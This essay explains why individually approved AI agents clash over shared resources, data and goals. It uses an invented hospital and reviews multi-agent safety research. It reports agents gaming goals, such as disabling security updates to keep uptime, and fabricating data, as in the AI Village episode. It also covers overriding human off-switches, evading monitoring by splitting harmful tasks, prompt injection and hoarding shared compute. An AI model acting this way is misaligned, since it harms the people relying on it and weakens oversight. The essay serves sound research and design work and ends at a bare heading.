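# Why individually valid AI agents can still conflict when they share resources, data and objectives

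## What makes an agent valid, and what counts as a conflict between valid agents

An AI agent is software that plans a task, carries it out using tools such as a database or a booking system, and adjusts to the results with little human input. Organisations that use agents often run several side by side but tend to test and approve them one at a time. Valid agents conflict when each does what its owners approved, but together they overspend a budget, overwrite one another's records, repeat work, or damage a goal they all serve.

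Such groups tend to grow without a plan. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) observed in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that business units automate their work independently, although they depend on one another. When a company hires someone, a human-resources agent may process the new employee while an IT agent opens the accounts and a finance agent sets up payroll. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted a selection of online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and had not yet seen any of them deliberately connect agents across business functions. The sample was small and reflects a single moment. The agents could still interact through shared documents, calendars and code, and in that situation nobody has examined them as a group because they were never designed as one.

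### Agents, mandates and approvals

An agent differs from other software that uses a language model because it works in a loop. Reid and colleagues describe a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, the surrounding software carries out the action, and the model takes in the outcome and plans again. Definitions vary, but the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists common features of agents, which plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. The loop matters for conflict because an agent reacts to what it finds, including other agents' work.

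An agent's mandate is what the organisation has authorised it to do: its task, permissions, limits and objective. An agent can therefore act within its permissions but outside its mandate. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a joint publication with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, describes an agent that installs security patches and can write to any file on the company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, which its file permissions allow but its patching task does not include. The objective is often a measurable goal, such as the agencies' example, "minimise downtime for this server".

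An agent has per-agent validity when, examined alone, it meets its specification and stays within its mandate. This standard covers only what that agent does, not whether its mandate was wise.

Approving an agent roughly means finding that it is valid on its own. IMDA recommends that organisations test agents before deployment for task accuracy, policy compliance and correct tool use. It also recommends that they consider what actions the agent can take, whether those actions can be reversed, and how much the agent decides for itself. In practice, a tester gives the agent a batch of tasks, checks the results against the right answers, and tries to get it to break a rule.

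The agent's surroundings do not change during such a test. The test calendar has free slots, no other program writes to the test database, and the budget is whatever the tester entered. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, criticized developers for building and testing AI systems in isolation although the systems will soon interact. Writers of guidance have begun to respond, and IMDA added a part on multi-agent risks in its May 2026 version. But an approval still describes the conditions on only one day. The Australian Signals Directorate warns of attackers who exploit permissions that a system checked only once, at start-up. An approval can also become outdated without an attacker, when another department switches on a second agent that draws on the same staff, even though the first agent and its test results have not changed.

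### An evening in an invented hospital

A hypothetical hospital uses three agents. The theatre agent, approved by the surgical department, schedules operations with the objective of shortening the waiting list. It may book a patient into any free theatre slot if the surgical ward has an empty bed for the patient afterwards. The ward agent, approved by the nursing department, assigns the nurses on duty to beds, lends out any nurse the ward does not currently need, and requests overtime when the ward runs short. The staffing agent, approved by the finance department, grants or refuses those requests and must keep the ward's overtime within 40 hours a week. The hospital itself limits each nurse on the ward to four patients.

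One evening the ward has 24 beds, 20 patients and six nurses. Twenty patients need five nurses, so at five o'clock the ward agent lends the sixth to a neighbouring ward for the rest of the shift. Half an hour later the theatre agent finds four empty beds on the ward's bed list and books four short operations for patients waiting in the emergency department. When those patients reach the ward at eight, it has 24 patients and five nurses, or 4.8 patients per nurse, so the ward agent requests four hours of overtime for a sixth nurse. The staffing agent refuses because it has already granted 38 of the week's 40 overtime hours. The ward breaks the hospital's rule until midnight, although no agent has exceeded its mandate.

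The limit of four patients to a nurse is a joint constraint, meaning a requirement on what all the agents do together. None of the three agents controls it alone, because the theatre agent affects the number of patients, the ward agent affects the number of nurses present, and the staffing agent affects the extra hours. A conflict occurs when a joint constraint or a shared goal fails, or is at risk of failing, because of how the agents' actions combine.

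The breach needed all three decisions, because changing any one of them would have brought the ratio back to exactly four patients per nurse. Without the four operations, five nurses would have had 20 patients. Without the loan of the sixth nurse, or with the overtime, six nurses would have had 24. Reid and colleagues call this pattern diffuse causation, in which many individually reasonable actions produce a harm, no single step is decisive, and an investigator can attribute the outcome only to the participating agents as a set. If a nurse from elsewhere had happened to be free at eight o'clock, the rule would have held, but the evening would still count as a conflict because only luck would have kept the ward within its limit.

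Three sound approvals therefore did not amount to an approval of the group. The same gap appears in research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) concludes that individually aligned agents do not by default form an aligned organisation.

### Five things that agents share

Sorting conflicts by what the agents share is useful because an organisation can list the shared things before it switches any agent on. The hospital and the examples about it in the table are invented.

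| What the agents share | How valid agents come into conflict | In the invented hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Resources: staff time, compute, money, a reviewer's attention | Each agent takes an amount it may take, and the amounts exceed the supply | Operations and a loan to another ward use up the same nurse hours |
| Data: records that several agents read or change | One agent acts on a record that another has since changed, or overwrites it | The theatre agent books a bed that the ward agent filled a minute earlier |
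| Tasks | Two agents do the same job, or each leaves it to the other | Both agents order a porter for one patient, or neither does |
| Outputs: instructions, plans and reports that people must use together | Each output is correct, and nobody can act on both | One nurse receives two instructions for seven o'clock, in different rooms |
| Objectives | Each agent improves its own measure, and the goal behind the measures suffers | Waiting lists and overtime both fall while care on the ward gets worse |

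Other papers use fewer categories. *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field, distinguishes contention for resources, as when several agents call one language model at once, from logical inconsistency, as when agents produce contradictory outputs. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) traces conflicts of interest to individual objectives that clash over limited resources, such as appointment slots. This combines two rows of the table, and real cases often involve several. The hospital ran short of nurse hours that evening, but the theatre agent had also relied on a shared bed list that recorded empty beds and held no information about nurses. An objective that rewarded one more operation contributed to both problems. A manager who looked only at the roster would find the shortage but miss the problem with the bed list, and the theatre agent would make the same mistake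 the following week.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' goals instead. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, meaning agents that prefer the same outcomes, like teammates who win or lose together. Two agents that each want a single prize for themselves do not have the same goal in this sense, because each prefers the outcome in which it gets the prize.

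In their driving experiment, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older language model, on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another copy on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. In 40 simulated scenes, the two specialised models failed to clear a path 31 times, while models without the special training failed twice. Either convention works if everyone follows it. Because the researchers picked two conventions that clash, the 77.5 per cent failure rate does not indicate how often approved agents conflict in practice. The experiment does show that agents can share a goal, follow their own rules correctly, and still fail to achieve it.

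Hammond and colleagues define conflict as a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ but are not wholly opposed. Formally, they count any outcome off the Pareto frontier as conflict, meaning that some other outcome would have left at least one agent better off and none worse off. In one of their low-stakes examples, an assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose one later and cancel the rest. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, generally secret and harmful to someone else, as when rival sellers' pricing programs settle on high prices.

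From here on, "conflict" covers miscoordination as well as clashes between agents with different goals. Inside one organisation, the two are hard to tell apart. The hospital's agents all serve the hospital, which suggests a common goal, yet each has its own measure of success. Reid and colleagues (2025) included mixed motives among the failures that can arise even when a single organisation governs every agent.

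The broader meaning of conflict also changes the test for it. Hammond and colleagues judge an outcome by the agents' own objectives, but a joint constraint belongs to the organisation and may not appear in any agent's objective. Suppose two agents in a department do better with every hour of computing they buy, and neither objective counts the cost. Both do best when both buy as much as they can, so that outcome lies on the Pareto frontier even though the department has overspent.

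The narrower distinction helps in choosing a remedy. Agents with a common goal can often solve their problem by communicating, since one can announce what it will do, the others can adjust, and none gains by lying. When goals differ, the other agents may have no reason to adjust to an announcement. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems grow more capable, but warn that conflicting goals may then lead to worse outcomes.

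### Faulty, hijacked and colluding agents

Some failures in a group of agents involve at least one invalid agent, so they are not conflicts between valid agents. A practical check is whether the failure would occur with one of the agents running alone. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that has the goal of maximising a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require a reboot. The agent has found a loophole in its goal, and it would do so even with no other agents on the network. More careful testing of that agent alone could reveal the fault.

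A hijacked agent follows instructions from someone with no authority over it. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent reads, such as an email. In what security engineers call a confused deputy attack, a party without permission for some action persuades an agent that has permission to carry it out, as the insider did with the patching agent. The party without permission may itself be an agent. The fault is still that one agent accepted an unauthorised request, even if the incident looks like two approved agents interacting badly, so the remedy is to fix how that agent checks authority. In collusion, the agents' actions fit together, and the harm comes from their success.

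An incident can involve both a fault in one agent and a problem in how agents interact. Reid and colleagues describe an episode in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025 four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. When asked to look up the list, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a plausible name, and every agent that came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed. They searched over four days, for more than eight hours each, while people repeatedly told them there was nothing to find. The invention was a fault in a single agent, and the shared file system spread it to the others. Correcting o3 would have left the agents just as likely to believe the next false file, and labelling files by origin would not have stopped o3 from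 inventing contacts.

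## Why approving each agent does not approve the group

Suppose the invented hospital now runs three scheduling agents, one each for surgery, outpatient clinics and vaccinations. They share a pool of ten relief nurses, and each agent may take up to four for a shift. Each agent passes a test on its own because it takes at most four nurses. Every pair also passes, because two agents take at most eight. But if all three take their full allowance, they need twelve nurses, two more than the pool has.

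Approving each agent establishes that it takes no more than four nurses, but the hospital needs to know that all the agents together take no more than ten. In general, a property that holds for each agent's actions may not hold for their combination. Testing larger groups doesn't solve this, because a group that passes can still fail when another agent is added. If each agent took just one nurse, any group of ten would pass, but an eleventh agent would exceed the limit. The number of groups to test also rises steeply as the hospital adds agents.

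Some requirements carry over from agents to groups. If no agent ever deletes a patient record, whatever the other agents do, then the group deletes none, because every deletion is some agent's action. An overrun is different because it depends on how many nurses the three agents take together, and none of them takes twelve alone.

A premise of Reid and colleagues' 2025 report is that, even within one organisation, "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Their claim is broader than the nurse example, in which the agents behave exactly as they did in testing and only their combined effect is a problem. Agents may also behave differently around other agents, for instance by repeating one another's errors.

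### Harmless capabilities that combine

Agents can also fail as a group by combining their capabilities. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a formal proof for this case. A property is compositional if a whole has it whenever all its parts do.

Spera describes a system as a set of capabilities, such as searching for flights, and a set of rules by which some capabilities make others available. In an ordinary directed graph, each arrow runs from one capability to another, so a single precondition is always enough. In a directed hypergraph, an arrow can also start from several capabilities, and the rule it represents takes effect only when all of them are present.

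To find out what a system can reach, Spera computes its closure. The procedure starts with the capabilities that the system already has, applies every rule whose preconditions are all in the set, adds the results, and repeats until nothing new appears. His worked example is a system that books a trip to Paris and starts with two capabilities, understanding the request and reading the customer's profile:

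1. Understanding the request makes flight search, hotel search and a visa check available, for a total of five capabilities.
2. The customer's profile and the two searches together allow the system to find the best price, the sixth capability.
3. The price and the visa check allow it to book a flight, and the price alone allows it to book a hotel, which makes eight.
4. The two bookings together allow it to issue an itinerary. The flight booking also allows it to quote for insurance, and the hotel booking to recommend local activities, which makes eleven.
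5. Both bookings and the insurance allow it to offer a discounted package, the twelfth and last capability.

In this model, a set of capabilities is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capabilities. Spera's proof uses only three capabilities, u1, u2 and f, where f is forbidden and the only rule is that u1 and u2 together enable f. An agent with only u1 or only u2 cannot reach any other capability, so each agent is safe alone. But the closure of their combined capabilities includes f, so the two agents together are unsafe.

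In the invented hospital, u1 might be the ability to read treatment records that use codes instead of patients' names, and u2 the ability to read the list that matches codes to names. If a research agent had u1 and a billing agent had u2, neither could reveal a named patient's treatment alone, but together they could.

The model treats a group's capabilities as the union of its members' capabilities, which assumes that the agents pool everything. Two agents that never exchange data might not reach f in practice, so the closure describes what a group could do, which may be more than it actually does.

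People have already exploited this kind of combination. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group had one copy of Claude, Anthropic's model, divide the work into harmless-looking tasks and give them to other copies. Anthropic's monitoring failed because the harm was spread across the tasks. The hackers planned this combination, whereas approved agents inside one organisation would produce one only by accident.

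### How much the theorem establishes

Spera concedes that the mathematics is not new and presents its application to AI agents as his contribution. Logicians have long known that rules with several preconditions behave this way, and security researchers have studied for decades how people combine permissions to gain access they should not have. Spera works for a company, Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers his methods. This commercial interest matters more for his claims about the method's usefulness than for the three-capability proof, which readers can check by hand.

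The paper's claim that "pairwise" models cannot represent the failure is about graphs in which each arrow connects one capability to one other, not about testing agents two at a time. A tester who ran the research and billing agents together could find the problem. But testing in pairs would miss a rule that needed contributions from three agents, just as it misses the shortage of nurses.

The model also leaves out the shortage. Spera assumes that using a capability never removes it, but a nurse assigned by one agent is unavailable to the others. An analyst could add a rule by hand that three allowances of four nurses lead to an overrun, but would have to calculate the total first. The theorem therefore suits access to information, which an agent can use without using it up, better than it suits staff or money.

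Spera reports that the time to find a closure grows in proportion to the size of the hypergraph, so checking one proposed group is quick once somebody has written down all the rules. His procedure can also quickly decide whether a set of capabilities is minimally unsafe, meaning that it is unsafe but becomes safe if any one capability is removed. For a set of ten capabilities, an analyst computes the closure eleven times, once for the whole set and once with each member left out. Some of Spera's other complexity results do not hold as he states them, including his claim that this problem is coNP-complete, a level of difficulty for which nobody knows a fast general method.

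Listing every minimally unsafe set can take a very long time. If a forbidden capability needs ten ingredients, and each ingredient can come from either of two capabilities, there are 1,024 minimally unsafe sets.

Spera also claims that detecting whether a combination produces any new capability is P-complete, meaning that a computer can do it in reasonable time but probably cannot do it much faster by splitting up the work. His proof covers only the narrower problem of whether the system can reach one particular capability. Another of his theorems states that new capabilities bring diminishing returns, but his own minimal example contradicts it, because u2 adds one capability by itself but two (u2 and f) once u1 is present. The central theorem does not depend on either claim.

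To see how common such rules are, Spera examined 900 recorded sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks, ToolBench and TaskBench. In 42.6 per cent of them (47.4 per cent in ToolBench and 36.5 per cent in TaskBench), at least one step needed several earlier capabilities together. An automated rule identified these dependencies, one team processed both datasets, and a planned replication on two further benchmarks had not produced results. More importantly, a step with several preconditions is usually harmless, like the discounted package in the Paris example. The figure suggests that rules of the kind the theorem needs are common in tool use, but it does not measure how often combinations of safe agents become unsafe.

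In a follow-up, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), Spera translated the model into Datalog, a language for querying databases. A single rule is enough to show the failure: if p1 and p2 are both true, then q is true. A database containing only p1 or only p2 does not yield q, but merging the two does. The translation makes existing database methods available, including ways to update an answer after a small change without starting again. The paper also attributes the 42.6 per cent figure to a telecommunications deployment, which does not match the public benchmarks in the first paper.

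The follow-up states another limit of the model. In the model, adding a capability can make a safe set unsafe but can never make an unsafe set safe, so every part of a safe group is also safe. This is not always true of real organisations. For example, a ward with enough staff could run short if the hospital switched off the agent that grants overtime.

### Agents that stop waiting for permission

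An agent's behaviour in a test may also depend on being the only agent there. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) found that agents can each be corrigible (willing to let people oversee, correct or switch them off) when alone but incorrigible as a group.

Their work extends *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model of one agent and one person. The agent can act at once, wait for the person's approval, or switch itself off. It does not know how good or bad the action would be for the person. If it waits, a perfectly rational person approves a beneficial action and stops a harmful one, so an uncertain agent has a reason to wait. But people make mistakes, and an agent that is confident enough that its action is beneficial may expect to do better without asking.

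Agrawal and colleagues calculated this trade-off exactly for an agent whose beliefs follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The agent prefers to wait when μ lies between −σ²/2β and σ²/2β, where β measures how error-prone the person is. If σ and β are both 1, the agent waits when it expects a value between −0.5 and 0.5. It acts if it expects a higher value and switches itself off if it expects a lower one.

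In the main example, one marketing manager oversees two agents, each of which controls an advertising campaign. An agent can override the manager's off switch and launch its campaign, wait for the manager's decision, or scrap the campaign for good. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 to the firm and the other campaign to lose 0.48. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget between them, so the result is 40 per cent of the first campaign's value plus 60 per cent of the second's. The table lists agent 1's expected payoff first, then agent 2's.

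| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

An agent is individually corrigible if it waits when the other agent has switched off. Checking for this closely resembles approving an agent after testing it alone. Both agents pass, because each has an expected payoff of 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching. When both agents are running, agent 1 expects 0.39 if both wait but 0.41 if it launches while agent 2 waits. Once agent 1 launches, agent 2 does better by launching too, since it expects 0.10 instead of 0.03. Both agents launching is a Nash equilibrium, because neither gains by changing its choice alone. It is the only equilibrium in which each agent settles on a single choice rather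 than choosing at random.

Both agents expect less from this outcome than if both had waited. Each launches because waiting would let the manager run only the other agent's campaign, and each expects that campaign to lose money.

The agents pass the individual test by only 0.01, but the problem does not depend on so small a margin. Under the paper's formula, if each agent expects its own campaign to gain some amount and the other campaign to lose the same amount, launching both is an equilibrium whenever that amount is above 0.3, and agents pass the individual test up to 0.5.

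An announcement would not solve this problem, because agent 1 prefers to launch even if it is certain that agent 2 will wait. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues gave a more hopeful example with two countries' cyber-defence systems. Each system receives 6 if both wait and 3 if both act, while a system that acts alone receives 4 and leaves the other with 2. A system therefore acts only if it expects the other to act, so credible communication could help.

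Corrigibility does carry over from individuals to the group when the two actions together are worth exactly the sum of their separate values. The other agent's action then changes the value of all of an agent's options by the same amount, so its preference for waiting stays the same. Even a small departure from that sum can break this. An agent that expects 0.4 from its own action waits when tested alone. But if the two actions together are worth an extra 0.15, the agent's value for acting while the other acts rises to 0.55, which is outside the range in which it waits.

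These are mathematical results about agents that calculate expected payoffs, choose at the same time and cannot communicate. The paper includes no experiments with language models, so it does not establish how often deployed agents would behave this way. It does weaken the case for relying on tests of a single agent, because an agent that always asked permission in testing may stop asking when it shares a manager with another agent, and may then exceed the mandate that its approval relied on.

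### When separate approvals do add up

If agents share nothing and cannot affect one another, approving each one separately is enough for any group requirement that is just a list of requirements on each agent. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) relies on this kind of isolation. Its method combines the guarantees of separate modules, checks whatever the combination adds, and treats the result as a single module that can go into a larger one. It leaves shared resources to "more general forms of composition". The hospital could isolate its agents by giving each one three nurses of its own, but then an agent with a quiet shift could not lend a nurse to a busier agent.

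Agents that share something need approvals that specify what each agent expects of the others. Engineers call this an assume-guarantee contract. The assumption is what an agent needs from its surroundings, and the guarantee is what the agent will do when those needs are met. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a refund agent that assumes a policy service supplies valid authorisation information, and guarantees to issue refunds only within the authorised limit.

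Formally, an agent fulfils its contract if, in everything it might do, either the assumption fails or the guarantee holds. So when the assumption is false, the agent fulfils its contract whatever it does, and an approval that leaves the assumption unchecked offers no protection.

For the nurse pool, each agent could guarantee to take at most four nurses and assume that the others together take at most six, for a total of at most ten. This assumption holds for two agents, because the other takes at most four, but fails for three, because the other two may take eight. If the hospital lowers each limit to three, the other two take at most six, so the assumption holds and the total is at most nine. The hospital can work this out by adding the limits, without running the agents together. If a fourth agent with a limit of three arrives, the hospital can calculate that the others may take nine,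 and refuse the agent or lower the limits again.

The reasoning looks circular because each agent's guarantee depends on the others keeping theirs. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to agents that learn by trial and error. Each agent may rely on the others to meet their obligations while it meets its own, and a program called a shield restricts the actions each agent can choose.

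For limits like those on the nurses, the circular dependence is harmless if all the agents start within their limits. Some agent would have to break its limit first, while all the others had kept theirs. Its guarantee rules this out, because it holds as long as the others keep their limits. Agents that act at the same instant need more care, because each must stay within its limit without having seen the others' latest move.

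### Why language-model agents rarely come with firm guarantees

An assume-guarantee contract covers everything an agent might do, including behaviour that never appeared in testing. This matters more for an agent built on a language model, which may respond differently to the same situation each time. Suppose such an agent never exceeds its limit in 300 test shifts. If those shifts are typical and independent of one another, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that it exceeds the limit in fewer than about 1 per cent of shifts. If three agents each keep to their limits in 99 per cent of shifts, at least one of them could still breach its limit in up to 3 per cent of shifts, or up to about eleven days a year at one shift a day.

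One response is to put probabilities into the contracts, as *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) advocates. But probabilities estimated by testing an agent alone may not hold when it runs alongside other agents.

The organisation must also state the guarantee precisely enough for a program to check it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in language-model agents. On one benchmark, when language models translated ordinary language into a formal planning language, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of the translations had the right meaning. A contract with the wrong meaning could pass every check and still permit what the hospital wanted to prevent. The review found no general framework for combining guarantees across several agents, and it lists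 contracts for agents with unpredictable behaviour as an open problem. It rates the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of its nine main claims, so the figures could change considerably.

A numerical limit is easier to guarantee because ordinary software can enforce it. If the booking system refuses every request for a fourth nurse, the limit of three holds whatever the language model does. Few requirements are this simple. Whether an agent has followed the rule "Do not schedule work that will leave another ward short" depends on what other agents decide later, and cannot be judged from any single request.

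Even a limit that software enforces can have side effects. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which a safeguard blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. In the hospital, an agent that cannot book a fourth relief nurse might take one from a ward instead, which would keep the pool within its limit of ten but leave the ward short of staff.

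## Competition for staff, compute and budget

Agents that stay within their own limits can still use up a shared supply, overload it with failed requests, block one another, or leave one agent with nothing. A rule that prevents one of these failures can cause another.

### Limits that add up to more than the supply

Overcommitment means that the agents' limits add up to more than the supply, as when three agents were each allowed four nurses from a pool of ten. Organisations often overcommit deliberately, because agents rarely need their full limits at the same time. Suppose ten agents share 60 processors, and each needs its full limit of ten in 30 per cent of hours. If the agents' busy hours are independent of each other, the pool falls short only when seven or more agents are busy at once, which happens in about 1 per cent of hours. Limiting each agent to six processors would prevent shortages,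 but it would slow down every busy agent even when most of the pool was idle.

The 1 per cent figure holds only if the agents are busy at unrelated times. If one event, such as a morning batch of test results, makes all ten busy at once, the pool falls short in 30 per cent of hours. Testing each agent alone can show how often it is busy, but not how often the agents are busy together.

Agents can also drive demand up by competing. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation, agents shared resources such as a fishing lake, and most of the language models available then used them up. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested competition for computing power. Five agents that produce images, text, video, code and speech share a server with a capacity of 20 units. In each round, every agent requests between two and eight units, and its score rises with the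 amount it receives. If the requests add up to 20 or less, the server grants them. Otherwise it multiplies each request by (20 ÷ total units requested)², so excessive requests reduce the total delivered. The table applies this formula to four cases.

| Requests | One agent receives | Each of the other four receives | Total delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five request 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 20.0 |
| One requests 8, the others 4 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 16.7 |
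| One requests 4, the others 8 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 11.1 |
| All five request 8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 |

In a single round, an agent receives the most by requesting eight, whatever the others do. But if all five request eight, each receives half of what it would have received if all had requested four.

The researchers ran five rounds under each of three prompts, and ran the whole set three times. The first prompt told the agents to prioritize their own quality, the second to prioritize staying within capacity, and the third to pursue both, without ranking them. After each round, the agents received a report of the allocations and cuts. They exceeded the server's capacity under all three prompts, although they lost less under the second and third, and some agents never lowered their requests. Three repetitions are too few to rank the prompts with confidence. But a prompt alone is unlikely to be enough,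 because the formula rewards any agent that ignores the instruction. A server that capped every agent at four units during a shortage would remove that reward.

### Overload through retries

Retrying a failed request is sensible for an agent working alone. A booking service might handle 100 requests a minute, with two agents each allowed to send 80. Either agent alone would have no failed requests, but together they send 160 in the first minute, and 60 fail. If the agents retry every failure a minute later, the service receives 220 requests in the second minute (160 new and 60 retried), and 120 fail. In the third minute it receives 280. Demand keeps rising by 60 a minute, so in the sixtieth minute the service receives 3,700 requests and still handles 100.

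The overload also continues after its cause ends. After ten minutes, 600 failed requests are waiting. If each agent then drops to 40 new requests a minute, the service can process only 20 requests a minute from the backlog and needs another half an hour to clear it.

Engineers often program software to double its waiting time after each failure and to add a random delay, so that programs do not all retry at once. This works well for a brief surge but not for a lasting excess, because the service cannot handle 60 of the 160 new requests each minute, however long the agents wait. A limit on retries stops demand from growing. If the agents gave up after one retry, and the service chose among requests at random, demand would level off at about 258 requests a minute and the agents would abandon 60 a minute. Somebody would still need to decide which requests the organisation can do without.

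*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a more extreme case. Researchers asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other means of coordinating. The agents soon set up background programs that contacted the system 30 times a second to get their jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests.

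Anthropic's explanation is that agents built on the same model, with similar instructions and tools, tend to make the same choices where people would vary. In another of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their separate copies of the code the same name. If this explanation is right, a bad decision by one agent suggests that many others are making it too, which also makes the processor example's assumption of independence risky.

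The explanation is plausible, but Anthropic did not test it separately, for instance by repeating the queue experiment with a mixture of models. Very different programs might also flood a queue if asking more often were the only way to get ahead. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and will not all run on its model. Anthropic also suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules for a shared system, but warns that the result would depend on the agents' prompts and on how readily the model collaborates.

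### Deadlock

In a deadlock, each agent holds something that another needs and waits for something that another holds. In the invented hospital, the theatre agent might reserve the last free operating theatre and wait for an anaesthetist, while a second agent, which arranges emergency procedures, has reserved the last free anaesthetist and is waiting for a theatre. Neither operation can start, although the hospital has everything it needs for one of them.

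A deadlock requires four conditions at once:

1. **Mutual exclusion:** only one agent at a time can use each resource.
2. **Hold and wait:** an agent keeps what it has while it waits for more.
3. **No preemption:** nobody can take a resource from the agent that holds it.
4. **Circular wait:** the agents form a circle in which each waits for something that the next one holds.

Removing any one condition prevents deadlock, and making agents acquire resources in a fixed order removes the circular wait. If the hospital requires every agent to reserve an anaesthetist before a theatre, the theatre agent cannot hold a theatre while it waits for an anaesthetist. The emergency agent, which has the anaesthetist, can therefore take the theatre and proceed.

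The same argument covers any number of resources. If the resources are numbered and an agent may request only a resource with a higher number than any it already holds, agents cannot end up waiting for each other in a circle. In such a circle, each agent would be waiting for a resource with a higher number than any it held, so the numbers would have to keep rising around the circle and yet return to where they began.

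With a fixed order, an agent may have to reserve an anaesthetist long before it can use one, and an agent that discovers a need late may have to release everything and start again. The order also works only if agents from every department follow it. The hospital could instead remove a different condition, by requiring agents to reserve a theatre and an anaesthetist together, or by giving a manager the power to cancel reservations.

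Edsger Dijkstra's dining philosophers problem is the standard illustration of deadlock. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If everyone picks up the left fork first, nobody can eat. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) gave the problem to groups of five agents that ran on the same model and chose actions simultaneously. When the agents could not communicate, groups running Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked in 90 per cent of episodes and groups running GPT-5.2 in 25 per cent, with three other models in between.

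Agents that chose at random deadlocked in 13 per cent of episodes. With 20 to 30 episodes for each model, the gap between GPT-5.2 and random choice could be chance, but the other four models clearly deadlocked more often. This fits the idea that similar agents make matching choices, since a random agent is less likely to reach for the same side as everyone else. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may deadlock at different rates. The benchmark also counts a deadlock as soon as all the forks are taken and nobody has two. An agent could still put its fork down at that point, so some of these groups might have recovered.

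Two changes to the rules each brought Gemini 2.5 Flash's deadlocks down to none in 20 episodes. The first was an extra paragraph telling even-numbered philosophers to reach right first and odd-numbered ones to reach left first. This prevents a circular wait, which requires everyone to hold the fork on the same side. The second was three rounds of messages before each action, whereas a single round left the deadlock rate at 87 per cent.

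Instructions worked here but were not enough in the competition for server capacity, probably because the incentives differ. A philosopher has little to gain by breaking a rule that lets everyone eat, whereas an agent on the shared server received more computing power when it ignored the request for restraint.

An organisation also needs a measure that shows whether work gets done, such as the number of completed jobs. In *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026), groups running a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, deadlocked in 87 to 90 per cent of episodes, with or without extra training by trial and error. An episode could earn a high score even though no philosopher had eaten.

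### Starvation

Starvation occurs when one agent never gets its turn while others keep making progress. If a hospital computer can run ten jobs an hour and always takes urgent ones first, ten urgent jobs an hour are enough to shut out a research agent permanently. The computer is fully occupied and every urgent job runs on time, so a manager who checks only those figures sees nothing wrong. The usual remedy is ageing, which raises a job's priority the longer it waits.

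Agents can also deprive one another of computing time by using rules that let them reorder a queue. Huang and colleagues gave agents A, B and C the same two-stage job to run on one graphics processor. The first stage took six hours and the second took four. The processor cost $30 an hour for the first 20 hours and $150 an hour after that. Each agent started with $180, exactly enough for its first stage at the low price, and received $500 when it finished that stage. The second stage cost $120 at the low price but $600 at the high one, which no agent could afford.

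In the original order, the three first stages would take 18 of the 20 cheap hours, and no agent could finish. But an agent that completed a stage could move one other agent to the front of the queue if it went to the back itself. If A and C did this for each other, they could both complete their two stages in exactly 20 hours. In four of six trials, A used the rule after its first stage, and it never chose B. In its recorded reasoning, A sometimes described an alliance with C and at other times noted only that the move had no downside for it and would disrupt a competitor.

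When the move was free, A and C tended to finish while B did not. With an $80 fee, A finished, C completed only its first stage, and fewer runs counted as monopolisation. The fee did not help B, because only four cheap hours remained after A's two stages and C's first, and B's first stage needed six. The researchers count a run as monopolisation only if some of the agents use up all the cheap hours, so leaving four hours unused improves the measure even though one agent finishes instead of two. The cheap hours could not cover all three jobs, so any queueing rule would have left at least one agent unfinished.

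### Human attention

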